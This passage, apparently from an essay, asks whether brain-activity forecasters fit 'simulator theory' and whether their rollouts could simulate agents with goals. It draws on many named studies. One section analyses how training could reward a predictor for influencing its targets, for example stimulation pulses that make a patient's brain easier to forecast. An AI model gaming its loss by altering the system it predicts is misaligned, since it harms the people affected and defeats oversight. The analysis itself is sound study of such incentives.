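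But the autoregressive Transformer's poor result on real brains may have more to do with the data and the design than with compounding error from feedback. When the researchers removed POCO's per-neuron part and had the remaining network forecast all 16 steps directly, it scored −0.971 on the same dataset, even though it fed nothing back. The autoregressive Transformer also did significantly better than POCO on recordings that the researchers simulated with an artificial network. They suggest that real recordings are harder because the signals change character over time and contain several kinds of noise.

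### Predicting a summary or filling a gap

MVPFormer, described in *A Foundation Model with Multi-Variate Parallel Attention to Generate Neuronal Activity* (Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), is the closest thing to next-token prediction on a large set of human recordings. The dataset contains 9,328 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 68 people, and the initial training used recordings from 18 of them. An encoder turns each five-second segment from each electrode into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The network then predicts the embedding of the next segment. Its attention mechanism handles a segment's content, distance in time and distance across electrodes separately, because electrode positions differ between patients.

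Despite the word "generate" in the title, then, the network's immediate output is a summary of the coming activity. The loss compares the prediction with the true next segment and with 30 decoys taken from other points in the recordings:

loss = −log [exp(s_true ÷ 0.1) ÷ Σ exp(s_decoy ÷ 0.1)]

Here s is the similarity between the predicted embedding and another embedding, and the sum runs over the decoys. The loss falls when the prediction is more similar to the true embedding than to the decoys. This discourages predicting that nothing will change, which would otherwise work fairly well because neighbouring segments are so alike.

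A program could feed the predicted embedding back in, since the inputs are embeddings too. But the similarity measure considers only an embedding's direction, so the loss doesn't train the network to get the length right. The program would also need a way to turn embeddings back into voltages. Alternatively, the program could use the network to score thousands of real segments from old recordings, draw one at random with a preference for high scores, and use it as the next input. The rollout would then consist entirely of real brain activity, although the joins between segments might not be realistic. Carzaniga and colleagues checked the predictions only against nearby and random future segments, then used the network to detect seizures and decode sounds.

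NEDS, the model in *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't forecast. Its data come from 83 mice doing the same decision task, 73 used for the main training and 10 held back for testing. The data contain spikes from 27,380 neurons in 20-millisecond bins, along with the animal's whisker movements, the speed of the wheel it turned, its left or right choice, and the odds of the stimulus appearing on each side. Each trial lasts two seconds.

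NEDS learns to restore hidden parts of two-second recordings of spikes and behaviour. When all the spikes are hidden, it acts as an encoding model, predicting them from behaviour. When all the behaviour is hidden, it acts as a decoder. Training also hides random pieces of either or both. NEDS uses the Poisson loss for spikes, so its output defines probabilities, but it only predicts moments within the same two seconds.

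One could make NEDS forecast by hiding only the end of a trial, but training with random hiding would rarely have prepared it for this. If training hid each bin independently with a probability of 0.3, it would hide all of the last ten bins in only about six trials in a million. The network mostly learns to fill a gap using the activity on both sides, and a forecast provides only the activity before it. This is presumably also why janus doesn't credit BERT with rollouts.

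Changing the training task would remove this obstacle without requiring a new kind of network. POCO's population part, for example, adapts POYO, a network designed to decode behaviour. The same architecture can therefore be trained as a decoder or a forecaster, and only its training determines which of the six properties it has.

### An encoding model needs a new stimulus for every step

The network for the mouse visual cortex takes film as input and predicts neural responses. It can't use those responses as its next input, so it must be given the next part of the film to keep predicting. janus similarly argues that in supervised learning generally, a model's answers can't be used to build new questions, so the model works for only one step.

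An encoding model may use information from earlier frames, but it will still predict the same average activity for two viewings of the same film. If the model also takes behaviour as input, its predictions might reflect a difference in hunger through how the animal moves, but someone still has to supply the movement data.

If the screen went dark, a forecaster given the volunteer's last ten seconds of brain activity could generate the next minute from its own samples, and the simulated activity might shift from the bread to something else. An encoding model could only keep predicting the response to darkness. It is closer to a lookup of responses than to a running simulation, though a good one can also predict responses to pictures that nobody has tested.

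Simulator theory applies most directly to a forecaster that outputs probabilities and takes its own samples as input. To qualify fully, POCO and the ZAPBench video network would need a different loss or a realistic source of noise. MVPFormer would need a way to continue from its own predictions. NEDS is in the same position as BERT. Encoding models and decoders do not qualify, even when highly accurate.

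### When training lets a network affect what it predicts

A forecaster could have all six properties and still acquire a goal if its training rewarded it for influencing what it predicts. The argument that it would not has two premises: training rewards only accurate prediction (premise 1), and nobody acts on the outputs during training (premise 2). Ordinary training on existing recordings satisfies both premises because a recording, like a finished text, stays the same whatever the network predicts.

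Premise 1 needs a small adjustment for POCO because its loss covers 16 steps together, and its squared error measures only how well it predicts the average of the possible futures, not their full probabilities. Still, the loss compares each forecast with a fixed measurement, and one forecast cannot make another easier.

When a network predicts embeddings, it can influence its own targets if training adjusts the encoder as well as the predictor. It could give every segment the same embedding and then predict that embedding perfectly, for a squared error of zero. A contrastive loss like MVPFormer's does not reward this, because the decoys would match the prediction as well as the true embedding does. Carzaniga and colleagues cite avoiding this collapse to a single embedding as a reason for choosing their loss. Such a collapse would change only how the network represents the recording, not the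 patient's brain.

Other training methods would weaken premise 2 much more. The main networks described here all learn from fixed recordings, so we have to infer these methods' effects on a brain predictor from how the losses work.

To reduce drift, a developer might train a forecaster on its own rollouts. The network makes one forecast, uses it as input for a second, and is trained to reduce the error of both. If training also adjusts the first forecast for its effect on the second, distorting the first can lower the total error. Suppose the history contains a clue that bread will appear in two steps, but the network's only input for the second forecast is the first. Shifting the first forecast by 0.01 adds just 0.0001 to its expected squared error and can pass the clue along, which might reduce the second forecast's error by far more. The network would then be choosing an output partly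 for its later effect, although only the effect on its own accuracy. This incentive largely disappears if training treats the first forecast as a fixed input when computing the second forecast's error.

With an adversarial loss, a generator of brain activity could avoid whatever it does badly, just as janus's image generator avoided drawing hands. Suppose 1 per cent of real segments contain a seizure. If a model trained with log loss gave seizures a probability of 0.0001, its loss would be 9.2 every time one occurred. An adversarial generator that never produced a seizure would leave out only 1 segment in 100, and each of its segments could look normal. A perfect opposing network would eventually detect the missing seizures, but a real one might not.

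Stimulating a living brain goes further, because the network's outputs can then change the brain activity it is predicting. Duan and Rajan want to extend POCO to predict how a brain will respond to stimulation, for use in treatments that react in real time. At 3.5 milliseconds per forecast, it is already fast enough. Predicting the effect of pulses that an experimenter chose is still ordinary prediction. Premise 2 fails if the network's outputs determine the pulses and training then rewards the network for the results. The network could then lower its loss by forecasting the brain better or by making the brain easier to forecast. In the volunteer's case, pulses that made her brain respond the same way to every photograph would produce a very low loss, regardless of their effect on her appetite.

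## What changes when the data are spikes and scans instead of words?

Writers usually tell their readers what the characters want. If a story mentions that a woman has not eaten since last night, a language model can use that fact to predict roughly what she will do next, and "hungry" may even be the next token it has to predict. The hungry volunteer's recording consists of voltages or spike counts and contains no such statement.

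This difference doesn't affect premises 1 and 2 of the simulator argument, but it casts doubt on the other half of the theory, that the things a simulator generates can have goals. Neither a weather model nor the storms it simulates have goals. Simulator theory is informative about a forecaster of brain activity only if something in the forecaster's rollouts has a goal, such as getting the bread.

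### The next word and the next 20 milliseconds

For the prisoner on hunger strike, a language model that ignores the strike might give "ate" and "refused" a probability of 0.5 each, for an average loss of 0.69. If prisoners in such stories refuse nine times out of ten, a model that takes the strike into account can give "refused" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss falls to 0.33. Tracking that one motive lowers the average loss on a single word by 0.37. Reductions like this probably help explain why language models sometimes infer a rough version of what a writer believes and wants, as Andreas argued.

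Whether a neuron fires in the next 20 milliseconds depends mostly on local factors, such as its own recent firing, the input from connected neurons and whatever has just reached the eyes. A network can learn a lot about these without any information about what the person is trying to do. On one of the worm datasets, for instance, POCO's per-neuron part did better alone than the full model. Since its forecasts gained nothing from the worm's other neurons, they are unlikely to depend on the worm's goals.

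A closer comparison in writing would be a model trained on the position of a pen, measured every few milliseconds while somebody writes a letter. Most of its loss would come from predicting the curve of the current stroke. To predict further ahead, it would need to learn spelling, then grammar, and eventually what the writer wanted to say, but each would account for a smaller share of the loss than the one before. A model can still learn about motives from low-level data, but many other things are easier to learn and reduce the loss more.

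### What hunger is worth to a forecaster

The size of that saving can be worked out for a simple case, with numbers invented for illustration. Suppose a neuron fires 5.0 times a second when the volunteer is full and 5.5 times when she is hungry, and she is hungry in half of the recordings. In 20-millisecond bins, the expected counts are 0.100 and 0.110. A network that ignores hunger does best by always predicting 0.105. Under the Poisson loss, the averages are

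ignoring hunger: 0.105 − 0.105 log 0.105 = 0.34165

using hunger: ½ (0.100 − 0.100 log 0.100) + ½ (0.110 − 0.110 log 0.110) = 0.34153

Knowing whether she is hungry reduces the loss by about 0.00012 nats per neuron per bin, or about 0.035 per cent (a nat is the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms). Most of the remaining loss comes from the random timing of spikes, which no network could predict.

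Yet hunger is easy to infer from the same data. While the volunteer is hungry, each bin from each neuron shifts the logarithm of the odds towards "hungry" by an average of

0.110 log (0.110 ÷ 0.100) − 0.010 = 0.00048

Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 takes a total log-likelihood ratio of log 20, or about 3.0. Ten independent neurons supply that in about 620 bins, or 12 seconds. A thousand neurons need six or seven bins, or about 0.12 seconds.

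These are averages, and in roughly one 12-second stretch in nine, the evidence from the ten neurons would favor the wrong answer. Real neurons also fluctuate together. If the counts of every pair had a correlation of 0.01, a thousand neurons would provide only as much evidence as about 91 independent ones, and the wait would be about 1.4 seconds. Even so, a researcher who trained a decoder on recordings labelled "hungry" and "full" would probably succeed quickly.

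The forecaster gets no such labels and can learn the difference only because doing so lowers the loss. Summed over a thousand neurons, the reduction is about 6 nats a second, which a large network with enough data could well learn to achieve. But the total loss is about 17,000 nats a second, and accounting for other influences lowers it far more. The reduction grows roughly with the square of the change in firing rate, so accounting for a movement that raised the rate from 5 to 7.5 would lower the loss about 21 times as much as accounting for hunger does.

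Scans can make a small shift easier to detect. For one neuron, the extra 0.010 spikes per bin from hunger are tiny beside the normal variation of about 0.32. Across a thousand independent neurons, hunger raises the total by 10, and the normal variation in that total is also about 10. EEG and fMRI add up far more neurons. But the sum shows the difference only if hunger pushes most of the neurons in the same direction. If it raises the rate of half of them and lowers the rate of the other half equally, the total stays the same.

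Even a forecaster that gains all the accuracy available from tracking hunger might need only a slowly changing variable that records that certain neurons are firing a tenth faster than usual. That variable would track hunger but have no connection to food. A state counts as hunger because it strengthens the response to bread, makes eating more likely and ends after a meal. A forecaster can learn those relations only from recordings that include them.

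### Why a longer forecast might need the motive

Brain recordings are closer than text to the causes of behaviour, and that advantage could outweigh all this. The volunteer can write that she isn't hungry, but the sentence won't change the state of her brain. Donoso's proposal relies on this advantage.

A forecaster also doesn't need to measure hunger directly, because a history of what the instrument can measure may reveal something it can't. One photograph of a pendulum gives only its position, for example, but two taken a moment apart also give its speed. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield, 2022) gives a general account of how models learned from data use histories to infer the effects of unobserved variables. It reports that such models consistently outperform physics-based ones for systems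 with few observable variables, such as those in hydrology. Its framework describes how a model may converge on the true behaviour of the variables it observes, but doesn't guarantee that a particular network trained on a limited recording will do so.

The motive's share of what a forecaster can predict also grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose 1 per cent of the variance in a signal comes from a motive that stays constant for hours, and 99 per cent from fast activity that keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step. If the forecaster knows the present value of both, it can predict the following percentages of the total variance:

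| Steps ahead | From the fast activity | From the motive | Motive's share of what is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 3.4% | 1% | 23% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 1% | 90% |

The motive is worth no more at 32 steps than at one, but by then there is almost nothing else left to learn.

When the forecast extends to an action, knowing the motive also improves the prediction more in absolute terms. Suppose a neuron in the volunteer's motor cortex fires 5 times a second at rest and 20 times a second while she reaches. The probability that she will be reaching for the bread half a minute from now is 0.9 if she is hungry and 0.1 if she is full. Knowing whether she is hungry reduces the prediction loss for one time bin at that moment by 0.030 nats, about 250 times as much as in the first example.

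Knowing that the volunteer is hungry rarely improves a forecast of the very next time bin, because once her arm is moving, her recent motor activity already shows the reach. One-step training could still teach the network to connect hunger with reaching, since failing to predict the start of a reach increases the loss, but few bins contain the start of a reach. If the network doesn't learn the connection, the simulated volunteer will reach for bread no more often when hungry than when full, however accurate each one-step forecast is.

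POCO and the ZAPBench models forecast at most about half a minute ahead, while hunger builds over hours, so hunger is effectively constant during one forecast. If the volunteer were hungry throughout one session and full throughout another, training could also store the difference in POCO's learned codes for the two sessions, and the network wouldn't need to infer her hunger from the signal.

### What researchers have found inside the networks

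No published study appears to have looked for a motive in a neural-activity predictor. The closest work examines encoding models of the mouse visual cortex, in which researchers can measure how every artificial neuron responds to any film they choose.

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied the network that Tolias and his colleagues trained on neural recordings from mice watching films. They showed it moving patterns of stripes, lines and dots, then compared its internal activity with published recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. The network predicts neural activity well, reaching about 70 per cent of the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow, but its internal processing differs from a mouse's.

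Different patterns produce clearly different activity in the mouse retina, but their activity was mixed together in the encoder, the network's first stage. The encoder also contained a group of units that responded strongly to everything, and the retina has no such group. In *Manifolds and Modules* (2025), a workshop version of the study, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues traced those units to an artefact of how the network pads the edges of its internal maps. The group disappeared when they sampled only the centres of the maps.

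The recurrent stage, which combines information over time, was the most similar to the visual cortex, though its activity followed simpler paths than a mouse's. The readout stage fits each mouse's neurons by mixing the outputs of many specialised maps. Bertram and colleagues do not consider this mechanism biologically plausible, and they call the network only a "partial digital twin". Accurate output was therefore not enough to show that the network worked like the brain, even for responses to moving stripes.

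The network also has modules that model the mouse's own state, including one for modulation. These would be the most natural places to look for something like a motive, but Bertram and colleagues set them aside to concentrate on the main visual processing stages.

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared eight networks trained on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. Each network was trained with the Poisson loss to predict the neural response in the next 48-millisecond bin from five frames of film. The networks differed only in the part that processes the images. After training, the researchers froze the networks and tested whether a linear classifier, called a probe, could read visual information from their internal activity.

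One probe chose the angle of a striped pattern from eight options, so chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent. Two of the networks predicted neural activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but the probe was 78 per cent accurate on the first and 61 per cent on the second. These two networks scored nearly the same on detecting a faint target. Most of the eight networks scored close to chance on the direction of moving dots.

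The study also offers some support for the opposing case. Nobody trained the networks to recognise angles or faint targets, yet they contained information about both. Across the eight networks, those that predicted more accurately tended to contain more of this information, with correlations of 0.79 for angles and 0.88 for faint targets. Lima and colleagues treat these as descriptive trends because there were only eight networks and they were related.

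Hunger would be a harder test than the angle of a line. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to angle, so a network that ignored it would predict their activity badly, but hunger may change their activity only slightly. Even a successful probe would show only that the information was present. To learn whether the network used it, researchers would have to change the network's internal activity and check whether the forecast changed.

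### Accurate forecasts from the wrong mechanism

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

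Simulator theory needs only simulation in this sense. A language model doesn't reproduce a novelist's brain, and the woman in its story has no neurons, but janus still counts her as a simulacrum with goals. A forecaster could therefore get the mechanism of hunger wrong and still generate a hungry volunteer. The wrong mechanism matters when it makes the simulated volunteer behave wrongly in a new situation, because wanting something is partly a matter of what a person would do if circumstances changed. For example, a hungry person whose bread is taken away looks for something else to eat.

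Recordings of undisturbed activity may not settle this. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both quiet, with equal probability. One possible explanation is that input arrives at A half the time and A then activates B. Another is that each area receives its own input, independently, 29 per cent of the time, and whichever area becomes active activates the other. Both explanations produce the same pattern, so no amount of passive recording of these two areas' on-off states can distinguish them. Silencing B can, because A is then active 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 29 per cent in the second.

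In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested networks on this kind of problem. They built two artificial circuits of 500 spiking neurons that behaved almost identically when undisturbed, although only one had connections from area B back to area A. They then trained networks to reproduce the circuits' activity and simulated switching area B on or off, which the training had not included.

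Standard recurrent networks reproduced the undisturbed activity best but failed under the new conditions. When the researchers silenced area B in these networks, area A became active on every trial, although the real effect was mild or absent. Their average error in predicting the change in how often the circuit became active was 48.5 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for networks with biological constraints. The two most useful constraints were that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. Making the artificial neurons fire in spikes gave no significant benefit.

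The same pattern appeared with recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. The constrained networks predicted more accurately how silencing an area of the cortex would change how often the mice licked. The researchers had recorded only behaviour in the silencing sessions, so they could not check whether the simulated brain activity was also right.

Those mice were short of water and presumably thirsty in every session, and the modelled brain areas handled touch and movement. A network could reproduce their licking by treating thirst as a fixed background condition, without learning what would happen in a mouse that was no longer thirsty. The same problem arises with the hungry volunteer if every session takes place before breakfast.

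Another source of error is that the instruments miss most of the neurons. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input. One was a line attractor, which holds the total in a self-sustaining pattern of activity. The other was a chain, which stores the total by passing the signal from one pattern to the next. The researchers fitted a model with five hidden variables to the activity of 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit.

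Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor, even though the chain has none. In each model, the slowest pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The reason lies in how a small model can remember for a long time. A self-sustaining pattern lasts for

duration = τ ÷ (1 − λ)

where τ is how long a single neuron's activity lasts and λ is how strongly the pattern re-excites itself. If τ is 100 milliseconds, a chain of 100 links can hold a signal for roughly 10 seconds with no self-excitation at all. A chain of five links manages about half a second. A model with five hidden variables can reach 10 seconds only by setting λ to about 0.99, which creates a line attractor.

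This matters for motives because, as Qian and colleagues point out, neuroscientists have used models of this type to argue that line attractors underlie the build-up of internal drives. A forecaster trained on the volunteer's recordings might likewise develop a slow variable that looks like hunger but doesn't correspond to any single lasting pattern in her brain. The error isn't inevitable, since the fitted model correctly recovered the real circuit from just as few neurons when that circuit was an ideal line attractor with symmetric connections.

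*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) also shows that very sparse sampling can make the reconstructed dynamics differ widely from the true ones, even in an idealised case with known equations. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models trained on the current and voltage of a single neuron, and warns that recovering the neuron's hidden states doesn't establish that a model has found the mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues more generally that many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data, so accurate prediction isn't enough to identify the right one.

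Extra information can narrow the choice of model. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), researchers fitted models to a simulated zebrafish whose true wiring they knew. A model without constraints largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another and relied on spurious feedback within the second group. A model given a map of which connections existed between the groups, but not their strengths, recovered both the direction of influence and the pattern of connection strengths. No such map exists for a human volunteer, and researchers can't silence parts of her brain at will.

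### What the recordings leave out

The signals that carry a motive may also be missing from the data. Hunger depends partly on hormones and on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and that most brain models leave neuromodulation out. Recordings from the scalp or the brain's surface also largely miss deep structures such as the hypothalamus, which the magazine Asterisk describes as part of the system that sets an animal's goals.

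A forecaster might still infer some of the missing signal from the recorded neurons, as Rupe and colleagues' account suggests, but only as far as that signal affects those neurons. If two levels of a hormone produce the same activity in the visual cortex for the next minute, a recording from there can't distinguish them during that minute, even if one leads to a meal an hour later.

Recordings cover much more of the brain in some species than in others. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Single-neuron recordings in people come from hospital patients and cover tiny areas. The best coverage usually comes from calcium imaging, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many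 types of neuron. Most recordings last only minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passive recordings alone often can't determine a model's parameters, so they call for experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons.

### What would the rollout be a simulation of?

A language model's rollout can contain a whole character after a few sentences, because writers describe people and readers are used to filling in the rest. A forecaster's rollout contains only the signals that the instrument recorded, so what it simulates depends on how much of the brain the recording covers and how long the forecast stays realistic. The divisions below are rough, and the judgements about hunger are inferences from the evidence above.

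| Coverage and realistic length | What the rollout simulates | Where the volunteer's hunger would appear |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred neurons, up to a few seconds | A stretch of activity in brain tissue | At most as a slight shift in firing rates |
| Most of one region, seconds to minutes | A brain region at work, such as the visual cortex responding to photographs | In a changed response to bread |
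| The regions for perception, drives and movement, over hours, with a body and surroundings to act on | Something like a person | In looking for food, eating it and then losing interest |

A rollout of the first type contains no simulacrum with goals. The tissue was once part of a person who wanted the bread, but the rollout includes too little of her to simulate anyone who wants it.

The case is less clear for a whole region. A simulated visual cortex that responds more strongly to bread when the volunteer is hungry reproduces one effect of her hunger, but it can't pursue food. If the forecaster also covered the motor cortex, its rollouts might include the activity that precedes a reach, and it would start to make sense to ask whether the simulated reaching depended on the simulated hunger.

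Whole-brain scans don't fit neatly into the table. fMRI covers every region, including the deep ones, but too coarsely and slowly to follow a single movement in detail. A good fMRI forecaster could perhaps simulate the slow changes in a person's brain over an hour, including some that accompany hunger, while missing most of the activity that turns hunger into an action. EEG records much faster changes but mostly picks up activity from the outer parts of the brain.

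The length of a rollout matters as much as its coverage. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models partly by the timescale over which they can learn, from seconds to years, and by how many personality-defining traits they reproduce. A rollout that stays realistic for half a minute could include the volunteer reaching for the bread but not becoming hungry or full. To show that the simulated volunteer wanted food, and wasn't just repeating a movement that often follows a picture of bread, researchers would need rollouts long enough to test how she responds to a setback. For example, they could remove the bread from the simulated input and check whether the activity that followed fitted a person searching for something else to eat.

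## What changes when the data come from a few brains, or from one?

Premise 3 of the simulator argument was that the same trained model will simulate agents with opposite goals. A language model can learn opposite goals because its training text comes from a vast number of people, many of whom wanted things that others were trying to stop. Brain recordings come from far fewer subjects. ZAPBench's recordings come from one zebrafish larva. Lima and colleagues compared networks trained on data from three mice, and *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* uses recordings from six. MVPFormer's dataset covers 68 people, and the NEDS dataset covers 83 mice. Near the top of the range, *Modeling mouse visual cortex* (Oliver, Ocker and colleagues, 2018) uses data from hundreds of animals, though all of them saw the same standard set of stimuli.

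Premise 3 depends on variety in what the subjects want, so the number of brains is only a rough guide to whether it holds. If a network were trained on recordings from a thousand hungry volunteers looking at bread, all of its data would come from people with the same aim. A year of recordings from one volunteer would include more variety, since she would be hungry on some days and full on others, and in some weeks she might be trying to eat less.

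### A shared core with a fitted part for each mouse

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the mouse visual cortex network from Tolias's group handles different animals. The network's largest part, the core, turns film into visual features and was trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. Smaller parts adapt the core to an individual mouse. One uses eye tracking to work out what the animal could see on the screen, another takes in its running speed and pupil size, and a third, the readout, sets how strongly each feature drives each neuron.

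To extend the network to a new mouse, the researchers froze the core and fitted only the smaller parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of recordings. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and real responses, corrected for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, the median neuron's accuracy exceeded 0.65 in all four new mice with less than 30 minutes of data. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to reach that level.

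The shared core also helped predict responses to kinds of stimulus that no part of the network had trained on, such as flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of recordings made during films were enough to score above 0.55, while the single-mouse networks again needed more than an hour.

Fitting the network to a mouse looks a little like choosing a persona for a language model. All the mice share one core, as all characters share one base model, and a small addition called the readout determines which mouse the network predicts. But the readout describes individual neurons, with two numbers for the part of the visual field each neuron responds to and 512 for the features it prefers.

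Wang and colleagues fitted these numbers for a mouse in which anatomists had also mapped the cortex with an electron microscope. From a neuron's 512 feature numbers, a simple classifier could predict which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68 per cent accuracy (chance was 25 per cent), and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32 per cent accuracy (chance was 9 per cent).

None of the numbers in the readout represents what the mouse wants. If the mouse were hungry on Monday and full on Tuesday, a readout for the same neurons would probably be similar on both days. Running speed and pupil size are more closely related to the animal's state, but removing the part of the model that uses them lowered accuracy by only 2.8 per cent. But the mice were only watching films, so their wants had little chance to affect the results.

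A language model also needs only new opening text to take on a new persona, while the mouse network needs recordings from a new animal and another round of training before it can predict that animal.

### Transfer to new animals

Animals working for a reward should reveal more about what they want than animals watching films. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) used more than 600 hours of spike recordings from 139 mice doing the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse got water if it turned a wheel to bring the patch to the centre. The researchers trained networks on data from 126 of the mice and tested them on the other 13.

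In the forecasting test, a network predicted the last 200 milliseconds of a stretch of activity. A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than each neuron's average rate, and 1 means it was perfect. A network called NDT scored 0.158 when trained on one session at a time and 0.177 when first trained on many mice, so data from other mice helped only a little. MtM, another network trained on many mice, scored only 0.131, probably because its training mostly hid whole neurons rather than stretches of time.

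Pooling data from many mice also improved decoding. POYO identified whether a mouse chose left or right with 63 per cent accuracy after training on single sessions, and POYO+, a version trained on many mice, reached 69 per cent.

All these networks still had to be calibrated on each new session, using 40 per cent of the session as training data to learn settings for its particular neurons. A language model needs nothing comparable for a new author because authors share a vocabulary, whereas even two sessions with the same mouse usually record different neurons. Bae and Cha (2026), in *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization*, compared 29,403 pairs of sessions from the same collection of mouse recordings and found no pair with a neuron label in common.

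Bae and Cha built a network that doesn't use neuron labels. It divides each trial at two events, when the stimulus appears and when the mouse first moves, and summarises the activity of all recorded neurons before, between and after them. They then tested whether a single decoder could read behaviour from these summaries in 53 new sessions, without any labelled examples from the session it was decoding.

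On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the decoder scored 0.565 for whether the mouse moved but only 0.038 for which way it chose. POYO scored 0.000 on both, even though its training had included the test sessions.

The movement score is inflated because the network receives the time of the first movement, and that time alone gives a score of 0.908 without any neural data. When Bae and Cha placed the divisions where they revealed nothing about movement, the score fell to around 0.2. The network also transferred to macaques to some extent. After training on mice, with its weights frozen and a new decoder added, it scored 0.232 for the direction of the macaques' reaches. An untrained copy scored 0.128, so about half of that score came from the network's design rather than its training on mice.

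Bae and Cha expected the decoder to fail on choice. Movement and arousal affect activity across the whole population, so almost any large sample of neurons reveals them, whereas the pattern that distinguishes a left choice from a right one differs between sessions. Hunger may make a volunteer more alert, and the pattern for alertness might be similar across brains, but the pattern for preferring bread to an apple may differ in each brain.

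If so, the core of a predictor trained on many brains would hold what its subjects have in common, and the parts fitted to individuals would hold much of what each one wants. Adding mice wouldn't necessarily add opposite aims either, since all 139 mice in BrainWideBench were working for water.

### One brain in many states

A forecaster trained on the volunteer alone is an extreme case, close to behaviour cloning. With a language model, janus argues, "it is the behavior of a universe that is cloned". Words can form new sentences, so a model that learns how they combine can continue a story about a person and a room nobody has described.

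*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* argues that a language model's simulation corresponds to a distribution over the processes that generated the text, usually with uncertainty about which of many agents were involved. A forecaster for one volunteer always predicts the same brain, so it only has to infer what state she is in.

One person's states can still vary a great deal. Recordings of her when she is hungry at home and full at work might let the network simulate her when she is hungry at work, a small version of what a language model does with words. Her wants also conflict over time, since she wants bread before breakfast and may refuse it afterwards. If the network simulates her correctly both times, that is a weaker form of the evidence in premise 3.

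If every recording of a person comes from before breakfast, when she is hungry, the network may not need to infer her hunger. Suppose she reaches for bread with a probability of 0.9 when hungry and 0.1 when full. Always predicting 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.33 on these recordings, and no prediction does better without further clues. If half the recordings come from after breakfast, the average loss from always predicting 0.9 rises to 1.20, while a network that tracks her hunger still averages 0.33.

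Variety in the training data provides evidence about where the hunger is, and it also pushes the network to infer hunger from the input, because a fixed hunger in the weights would increase its prediction error. In janus's comparison with physics, wants belong to the things that the laws govern, not to the laws. That distinction is less clear for a forecaster trained only on data from a hungry woman, because her hunger appears in every rollout whatever the input. Still, the hunger in its weights is a tendency to predict reaching, and a network that always predicts 0.9 doesn't want bread any more than one that always predicts 0.1.

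A model of one brain may learn much from recordings of other brains. The sessions with the electron-microscope mouse were short, averaging 42 minutes. Networks trained on single sessions reached median accuracies of 0.48 to 0.65, but the range rose to 0.58 to 0.76 when they used the core that Wang and colleagues had trained on the eight other mice. Part of the accuracy of this mouse's "digital twin" therefore comes from data on animals that may have been in quite different states.

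### When every example comes from one goal-directed agent

In *Simulators*, janus considers a harder case, in which all the training data come from an agent optimised to maximise a reward. The essay leaves open whether a simulator of that agent would become the same kind of thing as a network trained by reinforcement learning to earn the reward, or whether the difference in training would still matter.

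A network trained to predict an animal and a network trained to reach a goal could certainly come to behave the same way. If a mouse always takes the shortest route to water, a perfect predictor of the mouse will generate the same routes as a network that learned to reach water as fast as possible, and nobody could tell from the routes alone which network produced them.

The two networks may behave differently when something changes, such as when a wall blocks the usual route. Either network will do well if its training included blocked routes. Otherwise, the reinforcement-learning network will still do well if it learned a general way of finding water, and the predictor will if it learned how the mouse finds water. A predictor that had learned this would contain the same sort of route-finding as the other network, but would use it to predict where the mouse goes.

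The difference between what the two kinds of training reward is clearer when the mouse makes mistakes. If it turns the wheel the correct way in 80 per cent of trials, prediction training rewards a network for giving the correct turn a probability of 0.8, while reinforcement learning would reward it for making the correct turn every time.

The incentive to predict an agent and the incentive to pursue its goal coincide only when the agent always does as well as it can. Living animals make mistakes, get tired and lose interest, so brain recordings are unlikely to reach the limit that janus describes. Even at that limit, a predictor that matched the agent's behaviour could have acquired the agent's goal or only an accurate description of it.

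### Evidence that one brain cannot supply

The forecaster trained on one volunteer's recordings, like the network trained on one man's diary, has no character with opposite wants to simulate. Its rollouts therefore can't show whether the forecaster itself wants what the volunteer wants or only simulates the volunteer's wanting.

Invented probabilities show how much is lost. Suppose a researcher starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a language model has a want for food that affects its output. A model without that want would simulate the hunger striker faithfully with a probability of 0.95, and a model with it would do so with a probability of 0.2. If the simulation turns out to be faithful, the probability of the want falls to

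0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.023

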